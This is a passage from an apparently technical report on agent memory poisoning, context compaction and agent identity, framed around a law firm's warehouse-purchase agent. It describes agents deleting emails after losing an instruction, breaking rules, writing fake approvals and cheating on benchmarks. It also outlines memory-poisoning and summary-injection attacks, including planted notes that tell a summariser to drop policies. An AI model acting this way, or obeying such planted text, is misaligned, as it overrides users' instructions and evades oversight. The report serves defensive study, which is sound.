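Mao and colleagues also intervened directly, which gives better evidence of causation, but only with MiniMax-M3. The first three interventions in the table act after the agent has had the chance to save the claim, and their figures cover later questions in the same domain. The fourth, which has a weak and a strong version, acts before that, and its figures cover all tasks.

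| Intervention | Downstream failure with Hermes | Downstream failure with OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 36.3% → 33.6% | 37.9% → 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 36.3% → 30.3% | 37.9% → 31.6% |
| The agent must treat every note as unverified | 36.3% → 27.8% | 37.9% → 29.4% |
| A weak warning before the agent saves | 35.3% → 33.6% | 36.5% → 34.3% |
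| A strong instruction not to save the claim | 35.3% → 29.3% | 36.5% → 29.9% |

When MiniMax-M3 saved nothing, its failure rate over all tasks was 30.0% with Hermes and 32.6% with OpenClaw. The strong instruction brought the failure rate slightly below that level, and so did two turns of asking the agent to edit its notes.

The strong instruction cut the share of Hermes runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%. That drop alone should have lowered the failure rate to about 33%, but the rate fell to 29.3%. The instruction probably also changed what the remaining notes contained, and fewer of them indeed overstated the claim. Editing worked similarly. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, presumably with a correction beside them. An auditor who searched only for the original sentence would therefore misjudge which notes were still dangerous.

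Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rates among the three later interventions. But it would make the warehouse agent treat the lawyer's correction to the completion date as unverified too. Mao and colleagues did not measure how much useful personalisation each mitigation removes.

### Errors in derived entries

Correcting the note about the roof would leave the maintenance budget wrong. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied this problem in an agent that writes its own skills. The agent worked on command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2 for five rounds. After each round it distilled new skills from its work, and it loaded all the accumulated skills in the next. The paper describes the process as:

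*M*ᵣ = *M*ᵣ₋₁ ∪ *G*(*S*ᵣ), where *S*ᵣ ~ π(· | *M*ᵣ₋₁)

*M*ᵣ is the pool of skills after round *r*, *S*ᵣ is the set of new skills, π is the process that writes them, and *G* is any check on admission to the pool. The vertical bar means "given". The agent sees the old pool when it writes new skills, so a flaw in an old skill can enter a new one.

Without an admission check, performance rose until the third round and then fell. By the fifth round it was only 2 points above the first, although every skill came from a task the agent had completed. Some skills did harm by themselves, while others did harm only when they conflicted. For example, one skill might overwrite a file with a new completion statement, while another reads the old version to find out what has changed.

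Lin and colleagues found that deleting the skills that had caused the decline recovered only 17% of the lost performance. Skills written later had inherited the same faulty reasoning, usually with no reference to its source. An idealised clean-up that also removed every skill derived from the harmful ones recovered more of the loss, but not all of it.

A firm can remove contamination from a skill pool by restoring a copy saved before the harmful skill arrived, though it also loses the good skills added since. Shang and colleagues' conclusion that contamination is "structurally irreversible" is therefore too strong. They count a skill as a descendant if the agent had the harmful skill in its context when it wrote the new one. Their agent loaded the whole pool, so every skill from a later round counts as a descendant, and removing them all amounts to restoring the earlier pool. More selective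 removal would require a record of which earlier entries influenced each new one, and Shang and colleagues note that existing skill libraries don't even record which skills were in context.

### Entries planted by outsiders

An attacker can use the same path deliberately, which researchers call *memory poisoning*. The studies differ most in what access they assume the attacker has.

AgentPoison, one of the attacks that Lin and colleagues survey, requires write access to the store or to a reference collection the agent searches. It succeeded at least 80% of the time after changing fewer than 0.1% of the entries. But at the law firm, anybody with that access would already be inside the firm's systems and could do damage in simpler ways.

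Other attackers need only the access an ordinary user has. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which a user plants malicious records through ordinary queries and the agent later uses them when serving someone else. This is a danger wherever different people's conversations feed the same memory store, so the paper recommends defences such as isolating memories and authenticating users. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, point out that MINJA needs repeated exchanges and affects only later queries that contain a particular term.

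InjecMEM needs one exchange with the agent, after which the agent tends to give the attacker's chosen answer to later questions on a whole topic. The attacker can't read or edit the memory store but needs access to the weights of the agent's model. The attack carried over to larger and fine-tuned versions of the same model, but mostly failed on other model families unless the attacker had prepared for them too. An agent built on a widely used open model is therefore more exposed to this attack than one whose model's weights are secret.

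The least demanding attacks need no direct contact with the agent. In eTAMP, the attacker changes a web page that the agent visits. In *Hidden in Memory*, an external document contains instructions that the agent stores as if they were useful to the user, and that can take effect in a later session. MemoryGraft plants a false record of a successful procedure, which the agent imitates when it gets a similar task. These attacks are the most relevant to the warehouse agent because it reads documents from the seller's lawyers every week.

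Planted text can also move between agents. Lin and colleagues cite experiments on email assistants in which each recipient's assistant took in a malicious message and sent it on to its own contacts. In another study, a harmful input spread by pairwise chat through simulated populations of up to a million agents. A law firm's agents don't resemble those populations, but two agents that share a matter store give planted text an equally direct route.

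### Conditional and end-to-end success rates

Poisoning studies often report different quantities under the name "success rate". For an attack like InjecMEM, a later query is harmed only if the search retrieves the planted entry and the model then gives the attacker's answer:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(harm | retrieved)

Lin and colleagues report that the InjecMEM attack on a memory system called MemoryOS succeeded in 76.6% of cases in which the search had retrieved the planted entry, and in 35.6% of all queries on the topic. The first rate shows how well the model resists a planted entry after retrieval, while the second also depends on how often the search retrieves the entry. A defender could therefore lower the second rate by improving the search, without changing the first.

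The 35.6% figure is doubtful because the attack can't succeed unless the search retrieves the entry, and Tian and colleagues report a retrieval rate of at most 35.4% on MemoryOS. If 76.6% of attacks succeed after retrieval, the end-to-end rate would be at most about 27%. The published figures may come from tests on different models or topics.

The end-to-end success rate of an attack through documents also depends on how often the agent saves the planted text. If the agent saves it half the time, retrieves it for 40% of relevant queries and acts on it in 75% of those cases, the end-to-end rate is 15%. *Hidden in Memory* measures saving and later use separately, so its rate for later use is not an end-to-end rate either.

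A low risk of harm per query can still add up. With a 27% chance each time, five independent queries would give a 79% chance of at least one harmful answer. Real queries aren't independent, since a search that misses an entry once may miss it again for a similar question. Adding harmless conversations to the store also changed how often poisoning reached later tasks in MemoryDojo, a benchmark described by Lin and colleagues. A test on a nearly empty store may therefore give a poor estimate of the risk in one that has been in use for a month.

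### Checks before writing

Shang and colleagues propose testing each skill before any later run can use it. New skills go into a holding area. To leave it, a skill must have the right format, and the agent must do no worse on 14 held-out tasks with the skill than without it. A model also checks the skill for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. A second stage then assembles the active set, adding a skill only if the set performs better with it. With these checks, the agent improved in every round and reached a success rate of 72%, 10 points above the best round without checks, and the skill pool was about a fifth of the size.

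The agent has to attempt the held-out tasks again for each candidate skill that reaches this test, which takes time and computation. With only 14 tasks, a single changed result moves the success rate by about 7 percentage points, so the test can miss a skill that does modest harm or reject a good one by chance. The checks rejected some harmless skills, and at first the agent performed slightly worse with the checks than it would have without them. The method also depends on tasks that software can mark automatically, and no such test exists for an entry like "New roof in 2024".

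Lam and colleagues suggest checking each proposed factual entry for consistency with established ones before the system merges it. They acknowledge that this takes time and that protecting the store from errors also makes it harder to change. A strict consistency check would have rejected the lawyer's correction on day 6 because it contradicted the agent's summary.

Screening the text for suspicious content has a different weakness, because it can miss plain false statements. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Karunanidhi in which this happened. A filter can look for commands or odd strings of characters, but it can't distinguish a wrong completion date from the right one.

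### Authority tied to origin

A system can limit what an entry may authorise according to where it came from, rather than by judging its text. Lin and colleagues describe one such design, by Louck, which ties an entry's authority to its authenticated origin and to any explicit endorsement. This can be called *origin-bound authority*. It is meant to block three ways untrusted text gains authority as a system processes it.

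A false entry can spread in three ways. The first is summarising. The seller's lawyers write that the deposit should go to a new account, and the agent's summary repeats this without attributing it to them. The second is repetition by a trusted tool. The agent saves the account number in the firm's contacts database and later looks it up there, so the number now seems to come from an internal source. The third is false corroboration. The seller's side sends three documents with the same number, and the agent counts them as three sources. Under Louck's rule, the agent treats the number in all three cases as a claim by the seller's lawyers, unless somebody with the authority to endorse it, such as the supervising lawyer, does so.

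Louck checked the rule with TLA+, a language for describing systems so that software can examine every state a small model can reach, and supported the result with a mathematical argument. Both depend on the implementation labeling origins correctly. Like write authorization, the rule checks authority rather than accuracy, so it would not catch the client's wrong guess about the roof.

The rule is hardest to apply to derived entries, such as the agent's summary, which draws on 200 documents, some of them from the seller. If the summary has only as much authority as its least trusted source, the agent can do little with it until the lawyer endorses it. If the system ignores sources that contributed only slightly, an attacker may get through by contributing only slightly. MemLineage, another system in the survey, has this problem. It uses signed records of each entry's history to check sensitive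 actions, but its guarantee holds only if the system scores the malicious source's influence above a set threshold.

### Comparing related memories

A system can also look for entries that disagree with related ones. A-MemGuard, as Lin and colleagues describe it, retrieves several related memories, reasons from each separately and treats disagreement between the results as a warning sign. It stores the attacks it detects as lessons for later. RobustRAG generates answers from isolated passages, then combines the answers. It can guarantee a minimum quality of answer to a particular query if no more than a stated number of passages are corrupt.

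These methods work best when false entries are rare and independent of one another. In the warehouse matter, the superseded draft, the first summary and any letter based on it all give 14 August, and only the lawyer's correction differs. A majority vote would choose the wrong date because it would count copies of one mistake as independent evidence. Before comparing entries, the system needs to trace them to their origins and count each origin once. Reasoning over passages separately also needs extra model calls and can miss conclusions that depend on combining two passages.

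### Limits on what remembered text may trigger

Since some false entries will get through, the firm should also limit the damage they can do. Lin and colleagues cite an attack called MCFA, in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent used, in what order and with what inputs. Stored text should not be able to control an agent in this way. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES separate the instructions that control a task from the data the agent reads while doing it, and restrict how untrusted data can influence tool use.

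PerMIT requires confirmation of an exact value for a particular tool. The supervising lawyer might confirm one account number for one payment form, and a remembered number that differed by a digit would fail. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest varying control with the risk. Software could carry out low-risk actions automatically, show a person the evidence and ask them to confirm medium-risk actions, and require independent verification of high-risk actions.

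These limits protect against wrong payments better than against wrong answers. An agent allowed to email the insurer can still send a false statement about the roof, because nothing about the action is unusual. Confirmation requests also take people's time, and a lawyer who receives forty a day may stop reading them.

### When a filter discards good evidence

Every defence that lowers an agent's trust in outside material also makes the agent less able to learn from it. Karunanidhi found that stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore an agent's accuracy after poisoning but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

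Suppose the warehouse agent is checking the age of the roof. The matter folder contains the seller's maintenance log, which shows the roof was last replaced in 2009. The log has a similarity of 0.90 to the query. Three internal notes, including "New roof in 2024", score 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65. The store subtracts 0.30 from the score of anything from outside the firm and gives the model the three highest-scoring results. The log drops to 0.60 and comes fourth, so the filter removes the only document that could have corrected the client's guess, and the agent repeats the guess.

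False alarms also add up. At 200 proposed entries a month, a filter that wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate entries would discard 120 a year. If outsiders tried to plant one entry in that time, the firm would lose 120 good entries for the chance to stop one bad one. That may be worthwhile for payment instructions but not for notes on the building's condition. Lin and colleagues propose measuring how many planted entries survive while holding the false-alarm rate below a fixed limit, and separately reporting how many legitimate entries the system accepts.

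Rather than exclude outside documents, the law firm would do better to let its agent use them as evidence but not as instructions. The agent could then find the seller's log, quote it with its source and tell the lawyer that it contradicts the note about the roof. It could not act on a request in the log, or in any other document from the seller, to change a payment or a standing instruction.

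## What gets lost when one run hands over to the next?

On day 11, the supervising lawyer approved an email to the client's bank on the condition that it contained only the building survey. Later runs of the warehouse agent receive that condition only if every handoff includes it. If one handoff omits it, the agent still has the bank's address and the matter folder, so it can keep working normally and send the bank the lease too.

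Compaction is a handoff too, because the model can't recover what the shortened history leaves out unless the harness saved a copy.

### How one run hands over to another

Most harnesses ask the model to summarise its own work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) explains that this usually happens when the history fills 90% to 95% of the context window. The harness then discards the history and starts a new context with the general instructions, the summary and a request to continue. In OpenCode, the open-source harness used in the paper, the model must summarise what it has done, what it is doing, which files it is changing and what comes next. The summary prompt also mentions "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

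A harness can also clear old tool outputs without using a model. The version that Salle and colleagues tested keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent output and replaces anything older with a short placeholder. The warehouse agent would still have a record that it opened the lease on day 3, but it would have to reopen the lease to read it. Clearing doesn't affect the user's messages, but if the lawyer gave her condition in an email that the agent read with a tool, her words are tool output and the harness may clear them.

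Some harnesses save the full history before shortening it. In Managed Agents, the harness can fetch any stretch of the session log, such as the events just before a particular action. Anthropic says it does this because it is hard to predict which parts of a history later steps will need. The next run can recover missing details from the saved history, but it will look for them only if it has some sign that something is missing.

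The fourth method is to clear the context completely and start again from files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a version for building software. An agent called the initializer runs once and writes a setup script, a progress file and a list of features, which has more than 200 entries in Anthropic's example. Each later run works on one feature and leaves updated files for the next. According to AI Engineer's 2026 write-up of a talk by Anthropic staff, the pattern also marks whether each feature passes its test and uses Git to record every saved version of the files.

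The list addresses two problems. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the work half finished. Others saw that much of the work was done and declared the whole job complete. The warehouse agent could use a similar list of its 200 documents, each marked as read or unread. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes loops in which every run reloads its plan, notes and rules from files. The next run then gets a rule stored in such a file even if the previous run's summary left it out.

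Starting again can also improve the work. In a later engineering post, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its perceived context limit. A fresh start fixed this "context anxiety" after compaction had failed to. However, it required a more complicated harness, used more tokens and slowed the runs, and the files had to contain everything the next agent needed.

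### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails without permission (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but she said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

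Yue's screenshots, as Willison describes them, show the agent running commands to clear out old emails while she tells it to stop, in messages sent from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m. She wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

The AI Incident Database entry *Incident 1542* (2026) cites one press report and attributes the explanation to Yue. The screenshots support her account that the agent tried to delete emails in bulk and continued after she objected. They don't show the compaction or the summary it produced, so the cause remains her own diagnosis. A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she wrote "Do not do that", which is a separate problem of stopping a running agent.

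### Testing the explanation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and could delete emails without any further check. When its context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced the history with a summary, and a scripted user told the agent to keep going but did not approve any deletions.

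| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions came from 20 runs. Wang and colleagues stopped each run at compaction, then continued it five times from the same summary, each time with a different phrase such as "Continue" or "Go on". The instruction survived in five of the 20 summaries, and so in 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Losing the instruction seems to make deletion much more likely, although 20 summaries are a small sample.

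The last row of the table shows that an agent can break the rule even when the rule is in its context. In one failure, the agent wrote text that resembled an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but can't establish what happened in her inbox. It used one model, and Wang and colleagues did not continue any runs past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the increase might come from working for longer.

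### Which instructions disappear

Wang and colleagues also tested 15 *side constraints*, which are standing instructions about how to carry out a task. They inserted these into long conversations and research sessions, which they then compacted. On average, only 17% of the constraints remained.

A constraint's position in the history affected whether it survived. With one of the better summarising methods and a history of 100,000 tokens, 36% of constraints survived when the user gave them in the first message, 57% when they came in the middle and 80% when they came at the end. People usually give standing instructions at the start, where they are most likely to be lost. Calling a constraint important or repeating it helped in some tests, but neither made it survive reliably.

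Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real programming sessions. In 44 sessions between users and a coding agent, a model identified 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the constraints that described a feature to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

The gap between 17% and 81% has several likely causes. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and built many of their histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, whereas the programming sessions were real. Salle and colleagues also counted requirements for the product itself, which a summary needs in order to describe the task. Without those requirements, the remaining constraints survived about 74% of the time. A firm should therefore not apply the 17% figure to its own agent,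 but losing a quarter of such instructions at one handoff would still be serious.

### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do after a rule disappears. Each test gave an agent a rule, then routine work, then a request for something the rule prohibited. For example, an agent told not to email anybody outside the company might later be asked to email an outside lawyer. A program checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule. The study ran 1,323 trials across nine such tasks, seven models and seven test conditions.

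With the full history in context, no agent broke a rule. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule broke it 47% of the time, because most requests were ordinary ones that only a company policy would forbid. Compared with that baseline, compaction removed almost two thirds of the rule's effect.

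Compaction raised violations of company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Models often refuse requests that violate these norms even without instructions. The lawyer's condition is vulnerable in the same way as the company policies, because sending a lease to a bank is normally unobjectionable.

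Where the harness put the rule also made a large difference. Chen compared four placements, using three models and the five company policies.

| Where the agent received the rule | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message, which the harness preserved | 0 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

A *system message* holds the developer's general instructions, and many harnesses don't compact it. Memory entries lack this protection. If the harness loads a rule from memory once and later omits it from a summary, the agent acts without the rule even though it is still in the memory store.

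The 30% figure comes from deliberately short summaries. When Chen reduced the allowed length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Longer summaries would help, but the problem also appeared in software that developers use. Agents using a summarising component from LangMem, a memory toolkit, broke company rules in 95% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 70% with GLM-5.1, though each figure comes from only 20 trials.

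An outsider can also make a summary drop a rule. For example, a document from the seller's lawyers might contain a note telling whoever summarises it to omit old policies. Such a note adds no false fact that a later check could find. Chen tried several wordings, and the most effective one for each model produced violation rates of 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 85% with GLM-5.1 and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A long document with no such instruction produced rates of 40%, 40% and 85%, so the instruction added 25, 45 and 15 percentage points. These increases are probably overstated, because the best wording was chosen after the tests.

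### Good scores with missing rules

A developer might not notice any of this from an agent's results. Salle and colleagues tested agents on long tasks, including replicating research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, and varied how often the harness compacted their histories. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores hardly changed whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex was an exception when replicating papers, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

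No other handoff method clearly improved on an ordinary summary. Saving the full history to a file made little difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the research papers, and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. With only two runs for each task and configuration, the comparison could have missed modest differences.

The programming tasks came with three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them. Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are "compaction-friendly", because the goal doesn't change and the agent can find its progress by rereading its own files. But the rules were only in the opening message, so the agent could not recover them this way.

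Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so rules missing from the summaries can't explain why they began. The cheating could instead have caused the omissions, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary.

### Ten handoffs

Losing 0.92 of three rules means losing about one in three. If every handoff independently lost a third of the remaining rules, the share left after *n* handoffs would be (2/3)ⁿ. After ten handoffs this gives:

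(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017

Salle and colleagues found that the tenth summary omitted an average of 1.93 of the three rules, so about 36% survived. The losses were therefore not independent events with the same probability each time. If they had been, only about 2% of the rules would have survived.

One explanation is that some rules are much safer than others. Suppose a third of the rules are in summaries that always repeat them, and each of the others has a 46% chance of being lost at each handoff. The first handoff would then lose 31% of all the rules, but about a third would remain after ten. This is close to what Salle and colleagues observed, though other patterns would also fit their results.

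Differences between models probably account for much of it. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules and never omitted all three. The average was 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which omitted all three in 80% of its summaries. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted about 28 times per run on average and Claude Opus 4.6 about five, so the averages for late summaries mostly describe the GPT models. The average for all three models would mislead a firm that uses only one of them.

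Repeated handoffs are still dangerous. Each summary normally draws on the previous one, so if one handoff drops a rule, later handoffs have no obvious way to recover it. In Chen's experiment, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. A handoff every morning would create seven chances to lose the lawyer's condition between day 11 and day 18.

### When the successor is a different model

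On day 18, the law firm switches to a newer model. The new model may be better at following rules, but it can't follow one that the old model left out of its summary. Chen tested this by having one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agents broke company policies across 15 trials of each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
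|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke 7% of the rules when it worked from its own summary and 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek or Claude. Its good record in the main experiment therefore came largely from the summaries it wrote. The acting model also matters, because the violation rate for DeepSeek's summaries fell from 93% to 33% when Claude acted on them. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summary-writer rather than the acting model goes too far. A firm that changes models should test the pair it will use during the changeover.

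Task performance can also depend on which model writes the summary and which one uses it. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, write summaries for larger ones. On the research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own. GPT-5.4's score dropped by 0.16, to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell by more than half, to 0.18. Opus and Haiku come from the same company, which may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

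A successor can also inherit instructions it no longer needs. Anthropic added fresh starts to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished work too early. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Anthropic removed the fresh starts and relied on automatic compaction. A handoff note should separate the lawyer's rules, which still apply after a change of model, from workarounds for the old model's weaknesses, which the firm should retest.

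The safest way to change models is to give the new model the original records as well as the old model's summary. The firm could have the new model write its own summary from the lawyer's messages, the approvals and the latest documents, then investigate any differences between the two summaries. This takes more work than passing on a page of notes, but the firm would change models far less often than it makes daily handoffs.

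### Pinning rules outside the summary

Chen proposes *constraint pinning*, in which the harness keeps rules in a protected list, restores them word for word after every compaction and checks that they are still present. In the main experiment, pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. The pinned text took about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the ordinary history.

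A person or a program has to identify the rules first. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the harness attaches to the summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived in each of their three main settings. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the constraint rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

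This method would miss some of the rules that matter most to the law firm. It kept only 88% of constraints on actions, such as waiting for approval before sending an email. It also reads only what users write directly, so it would miss a condition in an email that the agent opened with a tool. The firm's staff should therefore enter important approvals themselves, or have the approval system do it.

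Pinning can also fail when the rule is present. An attacker may pose as the operator in a message and claim to replace the pinned policies. Chen found that such a message raised violations from 0% to 17%. A warning that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this only to 10%. The model receives real and forged updates as text in the same context and can't reliably tell them apart, so real updates need to come through a separate channel that documents and messages can't imitate.

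Finally, a pinned rule can go out of date. If the lawyer later lets the bank have the valuation report, the old pin would block a legitimate email. Each pinned rule needs a named person who can change it and an event or date that ends it.

### Permissions enforced by software

Software outside the model can enforce some rules regardless of what any summary contains. The firm's email system could let the agent send the bank only one message with one attachment, and check that the attachment is the approved survey. A run that had lost the lawyer's condition then couldn't send the lease. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, a deletion tool that required the user's approval would have prevented the deletions even when the agent ignored a restated instruction.

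Managed Agents applies this principle to credentials. Anthropic keeps access tokens out of the environment where the model's code runs, and a separate program uses them to contact outside services, so the agent can request an action without holding the token. This limits the damage if hostile text takes control of the agent. Checking whether the requested action follows the lawyer's condition also requires a rule about recipients and attachments.

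Many instructions are too vague for software to enforce. Of Chen's five company policies, software could easily enforce the spending limit, the ban on outside email addresses and the approved server region. A rule about how to send status reports would be harder to enforce, because the software would first have to recognise a status report. An instruction to be tactful with the seller leaves almost everything to judgement. The firm should use software to enforce rules about money, recipients and deletion, and pin the rest.

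### Checks by the successor

The successor can check the handoff before it starts work. It could list the rules it received, and the harness could compare them with the pinned list. It could also answer a test question, such as whether it may send the lease to the bank. If it answers wrongly, the harness should withhold access to email until a person has looked at the problem.

A model that reads only the summary can't discover what the summary left out, so it must also see the original instructions. Models seem fairly good at comparing the two. Salle and colleagues had a person label 110 summaries without seeing the judging model's answers, and the person and the model agreed closely on which rules were missing. In most disagreements, the model counted a rule as present when the person counted it as missing, so an automatic check would tend to miss some losses.

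The agent that wrote the summary shouldn't be the only one to approve it. Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own work, and that it was easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent criticise itself. But its early evaluators sometimes found real faults and approved the work anyway, and Anthropic had to adjust them several times before their judgements were reasonable. None of the three compaction experiments tested a successor's check by itself, so its benefit is uncertain. Such a check would be better at catching missing rules than at catching a model's failure to follow the rules it has.

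### A handoff note for the warehouse agent

On the morning of day 18, the old model's last run could leave this note for the new model.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Keep the summary of the warehouse purchase up to date and email documents to the people who need them. |
| Rules | The bank may receive only the building survey (supervising lawyer, day 11). Her approval covered one email, which an earlier run sent that day. Ask her before sending the bank anything else. |
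| Confirmed facts | Completion is on 28 August (supervising lawyer, day 6). The folder still contains a superseded draft that gives 14 August. |
| Unconfirmed | The client thinks the previous owner replaced the roof a couple of years ago. The seller's maintenance log gives 2009. On day 16, an earlier run told the insurer 2024. Ask the lawyer whether to correct this. |
| Progress | The summary covers every document up to day 17. Three documents arrived this morning, and no run has read them. |
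| Next step | Read the three new documents and update the summary. Do not send any emails until the lawyer has answered the question about the roof. |
| Workaround to retest | The old model often misread scanned tables, so earlier runs converted them to text first. |
| Records | Approvals list, sent email, document list and full session log. |

The harness should copy the rules from the approvals list, because a model that writes them from memory may shorten them. It should also add the time, the run's identifier and the model version. The model can write the parts on progress and the next step, since it has the best record of unfinished work and a mistake there is usually easy to find in the files.

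The unconfirmed entry records the client's doubt alongside the conflicting evidence, so the next run is less likely to treat a guess as a fact. The instruction to wait before sending emails is temporary, and the next note should omit it once the lawyer has replied.

The next morning's note should draw on the approvals list, the sent email and the document list again. If each run only rewrote the note it received, anything left out on day 18 would still be missing on day 30.

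## What should an agent's name or identifier refer to?

On day 18, the law firm gave the warehouse agent a new model and kept its old name. On day 24, the firm made two copies of the agent, one to maintain the summary and one to handle correspondence, and shut down the original. Suppose that on day 27 the correspondence copy creates a *sub-agent*, an agent that takes on part of its work, and the sub-agent emails the lease to the client's bank. The supervising lawyer had approved sending only the building survey. The email's sender name is "Warehouse Agent", which could refer to the original agent, either copy or the sub-agent.

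### What a label can refer to

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn that people choose the wrong tools when they confuse different kinds of agent identity. They distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated to it. An agent that works for months also needs labels for each run and for its whole history.

A label for the *weights* can be a hash, a short string that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. A *model version* is the name under which a provider releases a model. The law firm can't inspect the weights of a hosted model, so it has to trust the provider about the version. A *deployment* is a model together with the instructions, tools and access the firm has set up for it, so a document agent and a billing agent can share a model and still be different deployments.

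Chan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that two instances of the same model can behave differently enough to justify different treatment. One instance can go through many runs. An agent's lineage includes its copies as well as its successive versions.

The table shows how each label should respond to the three events.

| The label refers to | Upgrade on day 18 | Two copies on day 24 | Sub-agent on day 27 |
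|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or model version | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same if the sub-agent uses the same model |
| Deployment | Becomes a new version | Differs between the copies, which have different jobs and tools | New |
| Instance | New | New for each copy | New |
| Run | New | New for each copy | New |
| Lineage | Stays the same | Stays the same, with a record of the split | Stays the same, with a record of the parent |

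The original's history belongs equally to both copies. If the firm gave the old identifier to one of them, an investigator might not realise that the other had inherited the same memory and mistakes. The sub-agent's record should also show what it inherited. A sub-agent that received a copy of the agent's memory may repeat an old error, whereas one that started with a single instruction can have inherited only what was in it.

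A lineage label belongs in the firm's records. Giving the model a lasting persona is a separate choice and might affect how it responds to being shut down.

### What an investigator could trace

On day 30, the client asks what the bank received. Suppose the firm has a register of its agents, but its record of the email contains only one label.

| Label on the record | What an investigator could find | What would remain unknown |
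|---|---|---|
| Display name | Agents that use the name | Whether any of them sent the email |
| Model version | Every agent at the firm that used that model | Which agent sent the email |
| Deployment | The sender's instructions and tools | Which of several instances with that configuration sent it |
| Instance | The sub-agent that sent it | Which agent created it and what it inherited |
| Run | The steps that led to the email | Whether other runs made the same mistake |
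| Lineage | The agent's history, including the time before the upgrade | Which copy or sub-agent sent the email |

The firm needs several of these labels because it may have to act on different things. It can use the instance label to stop the sub-agent and leave the summary copy running. If the model's provider announces a fault, the firm can use the version label to find other agents that might have the same fault. If the sub-agent sent the lease because a run on day 3 had misfiled it as a survey, the investigator needs the lineage to trace the error to that run, before the change of model.

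Some researchers want to tie an agent's identity more closely to its model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) bases this identity on a hash of the model, a profile of the agent's behaviour, a cryptographic key and a record of the person who delegated authority to the agent. The main risk it addresses is that an owner could register a trustworthy agent and then secretly swap in a malicious model. Since the hash is only a claim about which model is running, the scheme compares the agent's behaviour with its profile to detect a swap.

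The behaviour check is the weakest part of this design. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to identical inputs and that configuration changes alter its behaviour. The warehouse agent's behaviour might also change after the lawyer corrects its memory. A strict check would therefore raise false alarms, and a loose one could miss a malicious model that behaves normally on whatever the check measures. Ramil and colleagues prove that their system detects tampering, but only under the assumptions of their formal model.

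### Binding an identifier to an agent

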